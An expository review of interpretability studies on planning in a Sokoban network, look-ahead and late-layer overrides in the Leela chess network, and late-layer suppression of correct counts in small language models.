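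In Llama3-8B, a linear probe could read the right answer with high accuracy from layer 16 onward. That result would fit a general procedure for subtraction as well as it fits a set of heuristics, and the researchers could tell the two apart only by examining what individual neurons responded to. They located the circuit using only problems that the models solved, but they also investigated when and why the heuristics fail to generalise.

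### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a network design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one move to the next. In the version they studied, the network runs its three layers three times before each move. In each layer, the state holds 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the grid. The network learns from rewards and has no built-in simulator to predict what a move will do.

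*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and other probes to predict the player's movements. Probes on the network's state did far better than probes on the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that did not work and then switched to a longer one.

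In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested whether these plans affect the network's moves. They changed the network's state just enough for a probe to predict a different action, then checked whether the network took that action. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The last column counts an intervention as successful if at least one of the alternatives worked.

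| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the player's direction, but editing the state with either rarely changed what the network did. Only edits to the box directions gave the researchers much control, and even these failed when they would have pushed a box to a place from which it could no longer reach a target. In a nearly empty level, the network followed an imposed path for four moves while the researchers kept intervening, then switched to a simpler path on the fifth. The network evidently keeps recomputing its plan, so a single edit does not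 determine its later moves.

These experiments do not explain how the network builds a plan, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of that process through the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that 59 of the 96 channels directly represent paths. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the player will move right from that square. Some channels represent moves due soon and others represent later moves, so the network can store two plans that cross the same square at different times.

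The network starts paths next to the boxes, the player and the targets. It extends them with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square to compute a new value from nearby values. For instance, one kernel extends a path one square to the right, and another lets it turn a corner. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the same kernels carry them back along the path, weakening a route that leads to a dead end. If two routes for the same box remain, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one wins.

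Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the channels and the weights:

- Clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. For the other 37 channels the drop was 10.5%, and for 37 randomly chosen path channels it was 41.3%.
- Editing the box-movement channels made the network take a different move in 86.3% of cases. Editing the channels that hold the immediate next action worked in 99.7% of cases, but these are so close to the output that the result says little about planning.
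- In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.
- Strengthening the path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4 helped the network solve a level of 40 × 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels.

The last result is good evidence that the network has learned a general way to extend paths, since it could not have memorised routes on a board of that size. Changing the stored plan usually changes the move, so the plan often determines the output. The account is still incomplete, because the researchers could not interpret 21 channels and the drop of 10.5% shows that the network uses more than the path channels to solve levels. However, they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting points.

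### How Leela chooses a move

Leela Chess Zero is a much larger network, and researchers know much less about its weights. The full engine combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and uses the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network by itself by switching off the search and letting the network choose a move in a single pass.

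Their version has 109 million parameters and 24 attention heads in each of its 15 layers. After the last layer, two separate output stages use the same activations. The value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head gives the move probabilities. (These "heads" are unrelated to attention heads.) For each square, the policy head computes one vector for moves that start there and another for moves that end there. The logit of a move from square s to square t is the dot product of the two relevant vectors:

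logit(s→t) = start(h_s) · end(h_t)

So information that the earlier layers compute about a move can affect that move's logit only if it reaches the move's starting or target square. This gave the researchers a reason to look for information about later moves on the squares of those moves.

A single pass through the network is enough for strong play. A bot that used only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best human players. The network learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it had to predict in one pass what a search would recommend, which may help explain its strength.

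Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, in which only one move keeps the player's advantage. They discarded puzzles whose key moves were easy for a much weaker chess network, because rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. Of the rest, they kept only those where Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set.

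In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move.

### Evidence that later moves matter

The researchers used activation patching to test this. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move became bad. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. Then they patched activations from the changed position into the run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time.

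In the early layers, the square that differed between the positions mattered most. In the late layers, the target square of the first move did, as expected from the design of the policy head. But in the middle layers, the target square of the third move stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average, even though the researchers picked this square separately for each puzzle. The second move's target square had no comparable effect, perhaps because the opponent's reply was obvious in most of the puzzles.

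The information then has to get from the third move's square to the first move's. When the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often moves information between these two squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight that the first move's square gave to the third move's was larger than any of the head's other 4,095 attention weights. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all the head's other weights to zero usually did much less.

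Other attention heads follow the way pieces move, and the researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, which should hide what the rook could do once it got there. This kind of ablation lowered the log-odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

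Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the third move. Its form imitates the calculation in L12H12. Given the first move's target square t₁, it computes the probability that the third move ends on square y:

P(y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

The probe learns U, V and c. After layer 12, it found the right square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela found it in only 15%, so the high accuracy depends on what the network has learned.

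The patching and ablation results show that the information is present in the network and affects its output. They are less informative about how often it changes which move ranks first, because Jenner and colleagues measured changes in log-odds. A reduction of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, where another move will normally rank first, but it lowers a probability of 95% only to 74%, where the move still ranks first.

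In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, and for L12H12 the pattern reversed, with the single attention weight mattering less than all the others together.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles and found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting the move to be played as the first. A probe identified the seventh move's target square more often than the same probe on a random network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. L12H12 helped the network use the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third, which suggests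 that the network reuses some components at different distances.

Cruz also grouped puzzles by which moves share a target square. L12H12 was most important when the first two moves ended on one square and the third on another. When all three ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The importance of the fifth move also varied by group, from strong to barely detectable. So there may be no single look-ahead mechanism that works the same way in all positions.

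Search means comparing several lines of play, so a network that looks ahead along only one is not yet searching. As Jenner explains in a forum post that shares the paper's title, a network could follow one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move without examining where that move leads. Jenner suspected that Leela sometimes does compare lines, but had only anecdotal evidence. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with alternative continuations. Interfering with the squares in one line often made Leela choose the other, as expected if it had represented both.

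### Look-ahead or familiar patterns?

A commenter on Jenner's post objected that none of the original experiments could distinguish look-ahead from recognizing patterns that span several moves. In the knight puzzle, the network might have learned that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white piece controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it could learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4. A network like this would also need information about h4, so patching that square would change its choice. On this view, the experiments show that the network uses the right information but not how it chooses a move.

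Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network could learn the pattern only for these exact squares, for any rook checkmate along any file, or for a wider class of attacks. The wider the class, the more the mechanism resembles general look-ahead. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed out that the attention heads seem to perform the same function in a broad range of positions.

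The commenter did not accept this answer, because a pattern-based network can also contain general components, such as one that computes which squares a bishop can reach. The commenter's test was whether the network can handle a combination that was absent from its training, such as an apparent checkmate that fails because a bishop can drop back and block it. A network that follows the moves would detect the block, but one that relies on patterns would need similar examples in its training.

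They discussed an experiment that might help, which would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, leaving one type of checkmate out of the prediction training but keeping it in the move training. If the network looks ahead, it should be able to predict the omitted type anyway by following its own moves to the checkmate. Jenner thought the result would depend on how broad the omitted type was and how much computation the two tasks shared. They did not reach agreement.

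The Sokoban research suggests what stronger evidence would look like. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out multi-step heuristics in their network either, but the later work found weights that extend a path by the same rule at every square and still work on a much larger board. Nobody has described a comparable rule in Leela's weights, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how its look-ahead works. Still, the objection concerns the kind of algorithm that produces the information about later moves, not the finding that this information affects the present move.

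Another limitation is the choice of puzzles. Jenner writes that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The study also excluded every puzzle that Leela failed, because the researchers needed to know which line to look for. A solved puzzle has one correct continuation, but in a failed puzzle Leela might be representing any of many wrong ones. The results therefore leave open whether Leela, when it plays the wrong move, has missed the winning line or has found it and played another move.

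## What makes the chess network drop its solution

Some of the puzzles that Leela fails are forgotten puzzles, meaning that at least one of its middle layers ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. A middle layer can rank that move first by luck or for a poor reason. If Leela's look-ahead failed on these puzzles, losing the right move would be weak evidence about whether algorithms determine outputs. If look-ahead works normally on them, something else in the network must outweigh it, possibly a learned preference for cautious moves. Leela's training may also have rewarded the wrong move in such positions. Researchers can test these explanations by intervening on the network and by reconstructing the training signal.

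### Look-ahead on forgotten puzzles

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, an early version of their study, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) noted that Leela's play improves sharply from about layer 12 onward (the fifteen layers are numbered from 0). Layer 12 contains L12H12, the attention head that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the expanded version, they repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead experiments using forgotten puzzles.

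The original experiments left out puzzles that Leela failed because there was no known line to look for. In a forgotten puzzle, the right move ranked first at some layer, so the winning line is a reasonable candidate. Sandmann and colleagues also kept only the 8,648 puzzles in which Leela, after the right first move, gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. This filter makes look-ahead more likely, so the results apply only to this group, not to all of Leela's mistakes.

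For activation patching, they again made a small change to each board to spoil the winning move, and accepted the change if it lowered that move's log-odds by at least 1. The original study had required the move's probability to fall below 10%, but many forgotten puzzles would meet that test before any change. After removing puzzles whose relevant squares overlapped, they had 5,597 left.

As in solved puzzles, patching the target squares of the first and third moves had a much larger effect than patching other squares. In the later layers, information again passed from the third move's target square to the first move's.

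An average could hide many puzzles in which look-ahead played no role, so the researchers also counted individual puzzles. In 85.9% of them, patching the third move's square lowered the right move's log-odds more than 95% of patches to random squares did. About 5% of puzzles would pass this test if the third move's square were no different from a random one. Sandmann and colleagues call look-ahead "present" in the puzzles that pass. Because the test measures a change in the final output, passing it also shows that look-ahead is active.

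The attention weight in L12H12 that links the two squares had an effect as well. Setting it to zero lowered the right move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it did more than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once. In the puzzle with the forced mate in two, this single change lowered the final probability of the queen sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%:

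before: ln(0.058/0.942) = −2.79

after: ln(0.010/0.990) = −4.60

The log-odds fall by 1.79 (computed from unrounded probabilities). Look-ahead is active in this puzzle, but the network ranks a quiet queen move above the sacrifice with or without this weight, so its choice does not change.

Probes identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on randomly initialised networks also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the gap reflects third moves that are harder to predict from the board rather than weaker look-ahead.

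The researchers also tested four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead. L12H17 and L13H3 behaved much like L12H12, while L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect. The lack of effect is not very surprising, since Cruz had found L11H10 and L11H13 important mainly when the first three moves all land on the same square.

### Did look-ahead produce the middle layers' answer?

Information about later moves can raise a move's score without being the reason it ranks first. In the mate-in-two puzzle, the queen sacrifice already leads after layer 0, with 45.7% of the probability. The next three candidates are also queen captures, and the four together hold 98%, so look-ahead is unlikely to explain the lead at that depth. The early layers apparently favour capturing with the queen, whatever happens next.

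Layer 12 changes the probabilities more selectively. It raises the sacrifice from 60.3% to 88.3% and lowers the next most likely move, another queen capture, from 23.3% to 3.3%. This is consistent with L12H12 bringing in information that the sacrifice leads to mate and the other capture does not, although the probabilities alone cannot prove it.

To test the connection across many puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues cut the attention weight in L12H12 and then applied the logit lens after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They used the 2,068 puzzles that had passed the patching test and where the right move ranked first at that depth. As controls, they cut other weights in the same heads.

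| Attention weights cut | Right move loses first place | Its log-odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-to-first-move weight in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Third-to-first-move weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Largest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The controls replace the right move as the top move fairly often because its lead is often narrow, with a median probability of only 39% after layer 13. Some of the 29.9% would therefore have changed after any similar disturbance. Cutting the look-ahead weight still changes the top move three to five times as often as the controls do, and the difference is larger when the researchers count only large changes in log-odds.

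In at least a sizeable minority of these puzzles, then, look-ahead through L12H12 determined the answer at layer 13. The result does not establish this for the other 70%. In some of those, information about later moves probably arrived by another route, since also cutting the matching weight in L13H3 raises the figure to 44.4%. Cruz's results give another reason to expect this, because no single head had a strong effect in puzzles whose first three moves land on three different squares. Sandmann and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds. But in other puzzles, a rule of thumb such as favouring captures may have ranked the right move first without look-ahead.

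The 2,068 puzzles are also a favourable sample, because look-ahead had already passed one test in each of them. When the researchers dropped that condition and used all 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the right move ranked first after layer 13, cutting both weights removed it from first place in 32.2% of cases, compared with 8.4% for the control. Their broader claim, that look-ahead computes solutions which later layers override, has direct support in roughly a quarter of these puzzles and indirect support in more.

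### Where the solution is lost

The researchers found that the solution survives the last layer's attention sublayer in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. Only the last feed-forward sublayer remains before the output stage, so it must remove the solution in these puzzles. This fits measurements on ordinary positions, where feed-forward updates are far larger in the last layer than in any earlier one.

In the mate-in-two puzzle, the probability of the sacrifice falls over two layers, from 88.3% to 30.6% in layer 13 and then to 5.8% in layer 14, the last layer. The sacrifice still ranks first after layer 13, so the change in layer 14 makes Leela fail the puzzle. But layer 13 lowers the sacrifice's log-odds more, by 2.8 compared with 2.0 in layer 14.

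Nobody has worked out which neurons in the sublayer that removes the solution lower the right move's score, or what those neurons respond to. To explain why the network drops the solution, Sandmann and colleagues looked at the kinds of move that the late layers favour.

### Measuring a layer's preference for safe moves

They borrowed their definition of safety from Stockfish, a chess engine whose older versions evaluated positions with formulas that people had written by hand. Version 8, from 2016, has separate terms for things like the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For each legal move m, the researchers computed how much the move changes a term c, giving Δc(m). They then averaged over all legal moves, weighting each by the probability p(m) that the logit lens gives it at layer ℓ:

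Δc(ℓ) = Σ p(m) · Δc(m)

They call the result the layer's *concept preference* and measure it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. All changes are from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a positive number is good for that player.

In a made-up position, a player has two legal moves. One is a sacrifice that lowers the player's king safety by 40 centipawns and raises the player's threats by 60. The other is a quiet move that raises king safety by 20 and lowers threats by 10. In this example, a middle layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 80%, and the final output gives it 10%.

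| | Own king safety | Own threats |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 20 = −28 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−10) = +46 |
| Final output | 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 20 = +14 | 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (−10) = −3 |

The measure shifts from threats toward king safety as the quiet move gains probability. Sandmann and colleagues found a similar shift in Leela when they averaged over 10,000 positions from games between strong engines. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 onward, this preference weakens, and the preference for protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grows.

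The shift appeared in ordinary positions, not puzzles, so it is a general tendency of the late layers. It accompanies an improvement in play and may contribute to it. In a tournament between the policies of the different layers, the rating rose from 1,117 at layer 11 to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. This fits the idea of a prior that is right on average but wrong in exceptional positions.

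But the formula doesn't show why a layer favours a move. In the made-up position, the final output might favour the quiet move only because it keeps more pieces on the board, and the measured preference for king safety would still rise. The measure also covers only one move, so when a player gives up a queen to force mate, Stockfish's terms describe the board right after the sacrifice and leave out the mate that follows. To find out whether caution makes Leela drop its solutions, the researchers had to change the network.

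### Steering against caution

They did this by steering. For each concept and layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would alter the concept preference of the final output. The answer is a gradient, which is the direction in which a small step raises that preference fastest. They averaged the gradient over 10,000 positions from engine games and over all 64 squares. This gave one direction g for each concept and layer, which they added to the vector of every square:

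h′ = h + α · n · g/‖g‖

Dividing by ‖g‖ gives the direction a length of 1, and n is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer. Setting α = −0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as the average activation to every square, in the direction that should lower the preference. A gradient is reliable only for small steps, and this step is large, so the formula does not guarantee that the preference will fall.

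The researchers tried six strengths in both directions on 10,000 general puzzles. To avoid choosing a strength that only worked by chance, they picked the best one on a random half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 200 splits. As a baseline, they put 50 random directions through the same procedure.

Without steering, Leela solved 88.6% of the puzzles. Steering at layer 13 to weaken its preference for reducing the opponent's threats raised this to 92.4%, the best result. Steering toward its own threats or toward exposing the opponent's king gave a solve rate of at least 91.8% at the best layer for each. Steering against the safety of its own king helped only in the last layers, where the solve rate reached 90.9%. For all four concepts, performance improved when steering favoured riskier play.

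On the full set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the best steering setting solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The researchers then applied the same setting to their separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. After they removed the puzzles that appeared in both sets, steering recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the remaining 8,595.

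This is strong evidence that a fairly simple change can restore most of the lost solutions. It is weaker evidence that the change works by removing an override, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In the same set, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles. These percentages imply that roughly 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles. In the other 240 or so, nearly half of the gains, no layer had ever ranked the right move first, so there was no earlier answer to restore.

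The safety prior could still be involved in those 240 puzzles. It might have kept the right move in second place at every layer, so the logit lens never showed it as the top choice. Steering succeeded more often on forgotten puzzles, but this is also inconclusive. In the larger forgotten collection, the right move has a median probability of 15.9% in the final output, which is often close enough to the top for a general push toward bold moves to make it the top choice.

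Bold moves are also correct unusually often in puzzles. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. A push toward captures and checks would raise the solve rate even if it had nothing to do with safety. Solve rates on puzzles are weak evidence of how much the same push would hurt play in an ordinary game, where a cautious move is more often right.

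Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this objection. For 31 of Stockfish's concepts, they measured how well each separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Steering with concepts that separated these moves better did tend to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (1 would mean identical orderings). They then used the 27 concepts outside the safety group to predict how well steering works from the degree of separation. Three of the four safety concepts beat this prediction by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical error for the other concepts. The fourth, the safety of one's own king, beat it only slightly.

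Move types therefore explain only part of the effect. Other concepts also beat the random directions, though by less and at fewer layers. When the researchers ran the selection procedure over all concepts, layers and strengths, it selected a safety concept in every one of the 200 splits, and the opponent's threats at layer 13 in 180 of them. Of the directions they tried, those related to safety are clearly the most useful. However, Stockfish's terms overlap, and the researchers decided which four to group under safety.

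The best evidence that steering acts on the override comes from steering much earlier in the network, at layer 2. A push there toward exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, although Leela now failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this setting recovered, the right move's probability hardly rose through the middle layers, where it should have risen if steering had helped the network find better moves. About three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer, which now lowered the right move's probability in only 32% of these puzzles.

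We would expect that pattern if the push made the final layer less biased against risky moves. The analysis covers only puzzles in which steering worked, so it cannot show how often this happens. However, the pattern makes it less likely that steering solves forgotten puzzles by building a stronger solution in the middle layers.

### Was the network trained to play the wrong move?

Leela's policy head learned to predict the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search favoured the quiet move in these positions, the final layer would only be doing what it was trained to do. Checking this requires some detail about how the search works.

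Each round of Monte Carlo tree search starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree of continuations until it reaches a position that the network has not evaluated. The value head evaluates that position, and the search passes the result back up to every move along the path. On the way down, it always follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result found below the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy head assigns to the move, N is the number of visits to the move, and T is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The factor c grows slowly as visits accumulate. The second term favours moves with high P but shrinks as N grows, so Q eventually determines the choice.

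The mate-in-two puzzle shows how this can correct the policy head. Suppose the search has made 16 visits, including 8 to the quiet queen move and 1 to the sacrifice, and c is 1.75. The policy head assigns a probability of 37% to the quiet move and 5.8% to the sacrifice. The value head assigns a 98.9% probability to a loss after the quiet move, so Q is about −0.99, and a 99.8% probability to a win after the sacrifice, so Q is about +1.00.

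quiet move: −0.99 + 1.75 × 0.37 × 4/9 = −0.70

sacrifice: 1.00 + 1.75 × 0.058 × 4/2 = 1.20

The search now strongly favours the sacrifice, although the policy head ranked it far lower. A single visit was enough because the value head rates the position as clearly winning once the sacrifice has been played. Before the move, it gives the player only a 1.4% chance of winning. The contrast is milder in the other forgotten puzzles, where the average win probability is 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the right move.

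The difficulty is therefore getting a move its first visit. During training, Leela adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities for the first move of each search and scores every unvisited first move as a certain win. As a result, the search tries each legal move at least once, however low its probability. The policy head then learns to predict each move's share of the visits.

Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on all 8,648 forgotten puzzles, with the settings used to produce Leela's training data. On average, the resulting target put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, and the right move received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. In most of the 49 exceptions, the value head wrongly rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search gave that move few visits.

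They also compared the target with the move probabilities after layer 13 and in the final output, using the same measure of error as in training:

loss = −Σ target(m) · ln p(m)

On forgotten puzzles, the last layer moved the network away from its target, raising the average loss from 1.72 after layer 13 to 2.22 in the final output. On solved puzzles, it lowered the loss from 1.03 to 0.52. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers selected the forgotten puzzles for their wrong final outputs. The 93.1% figure does not depend on this comparison, and it rules out the idea that the search would have trained Leela to play the quiet move in these positions.

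Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the override is a failure of the network and not of its training objective. Their result does rule out a training target that favoured the wrong move in these positions. But training minimises an average over positions, so a prior that helps in ordinary positions can persist even if it fails in these puzzles, which the researchers think most likely never came up in training. Training could therefore still have produced the safety prior.

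### What the search costs

In real games, Leela's search adds no noise and gives unvisited moves a lower starting value. The search may therefore take longer to first visit a move that the policy head rates as unlikely. To measure this delay, the researchers ran the engine with different search budgets. They compared the normal network with a version that takes its policy from the logit lens after layer 13 and keeps the same value head. The table shows the share of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move. A node is one position in the search tree, and with a budget of one node the engine plays the policy head's top move.

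| Search budget (nodes) | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

With enough search, the override almost disappears from Leela's play. Leela solves more than half of the forgotten puzzles with 8 nodes of search and 92% with 128. It would reach that rate with fewer nodes if it used the policy from layer 13, which would solve more than 20 percentage points more of the puzzles at 8 nodes.

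Leela still benefits from its last layer. Without search, the final layer gets the solved puzzles right, while the policy from layer 13 misses almost a quarter of them. This gap shrinks to 1.4 percentage points at 8 nodes of search, so on these puzzles the last layer helps mainly when there is little or no search. The two puzzle sets are also far from representative of chess as a whole. In the tournament between layers, where every policy played complete games without search, the full network was about 600 rating points stronger than layer 13.

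### Limits, and models that do not search

Sandmann and colleagues say they cannot explain precisely how the network implements its safety priors. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the causal experiments on only one network. All of these networks normalise the residual stream after every sublayer, unlike most current language models. The study therefore cannot show whether its findings are specific to chess or this architecture, or apply to neural networks in general. Stockfish's terms are only proxies for Leela's own representations, which may not match any of them.

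They still argue that similar overrides could arise in models deployed without search. An override requires only a learned prior, which they think nearly every trained model has, and an internal computation that conflicts with it late in the network. In Leela, search hides much of the problem because it keeps evaluating positions until it settles on the better move. Without search, the override would reach the output directly.

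The argument extends to reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one common form of training, the model produces several complete attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to Leela's training because both models learn from the results of their own exploration. But Leela's search tries every legal first move and can abandon a bad one when the value head predicts a loss, whereas a reasoning model learns only from the attempts it happens to produce.

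This part is an analogy, which the researchers did not test on a language model. The underlying arithmetic is simple, though. If a prior leaves a right solution with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and training samples 16 attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

In the other 98.4% of cases every attempt fails, and training has no successful attempt to make more likely.

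## Language models that encode the right answer and give a default one

If late layers override specific answers wherever a learned default competes with them, language models should show this behaviour even when the prompt doesn't suggest a wrong answer. Counting tasks are a good way to test this because small language models often miscount the letters in a word or the words in a list, and their mistakes are regular enough to suggest a default.

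### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the model's answer. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

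The base models, which had only learned to predict text, did about that well. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time. Datta and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from ordinary text, where a letter that occurs in a word usually occurs once. The Llama models gave each possible answer about equally often, with little relation to the right count, so their mistakes are harder to describe as a default. Versions further trained to follow instructions scored around 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2".

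Yet linear probes could recover the count. For each letter, the researchers trained a probe on words with different counts and tested it on words that it had not seen. Its accuracy depended on where in the prompt it read the activations:

- At individual tokens inside the word, it exceeded 90% in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B.
- At the last token of the word, it exceeded 80% in most layers of all the models.
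- At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to predict the answer, it stayed below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B.

The drop at the end of the prompt suggests that the network loses some of the information on the way to the answer, before any late layer could suppress it.

Testing the probe on new words rules out the possibility that it memorised the count for each word, which is why Datta and colleagues did not use Hewitt and Liang's random-label control. The probe could still rely on something correlated with the count, such as word length. A word with three e's is usually longer than a word with none, so a probe that could read only length would beat chance.

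To find out where the count goes missing, the researchers applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly. They measured the gap between the probability of the model's final answer and the probability of the right one, and counted any growth in this gap as suppression. It grew mainly in the last two layers:

| Sublayer | Growth of the gap, Qwen2.5-3B | Growth of the gap, Llama-3.2-3B |
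|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| Feed-forward, last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

But the gap can grow without any layer pushing the right answer down. Suppose the lens gives 10% to "1" before the last layer, 5% to the right answer, "2", and the rest to words that are not numbers. After the last layer, it gives 60% to "1" and 30% to "2". The gap has grown from 5 to 30 percentage points, even though the right answer is now six times as probable as before. It is still half as probable as "1".

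Something similar may have happened in Qwen. Datta and colleagues report that its last layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30%. If this figure is in percentage points and covers the same prompts, the right answer must have gained about 13 points, since the gap grew by only 17. An override would also require the right count to have ranked first at some earlier layer, and an average gap does not show how often it did.

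Datta and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of prompts with different counts, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada", copying activations from one run into the other. No single attention head consistently carried the count. Patching one head in Qwen2.5-3B made the right answer less likely, which they take as a further sign of suppression. They place this head in the last layer, although its label, L32H4, would put it a few layers earlier in a model with 36 layers. They did not ablate any of the components they suspect of suppression, so their experiments do not show whether Qwen would count correctly without them.

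### Counting repeated words

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, removed the suspected component in a simpler task, counting how many times "apple" appears in a list that contains nothing else. When the word appeared ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answered "8", Llama-3.2-3B answered "14" and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "8". Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

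The wrong answers hardly depend on the length of the list. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, answered "8" for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, and the answers began to rise only beyond about 30 apples. In each of the three failing models, Venkatesh traced the final wrong number to a feed-forward sublayer at 85–93% of the network's depth.

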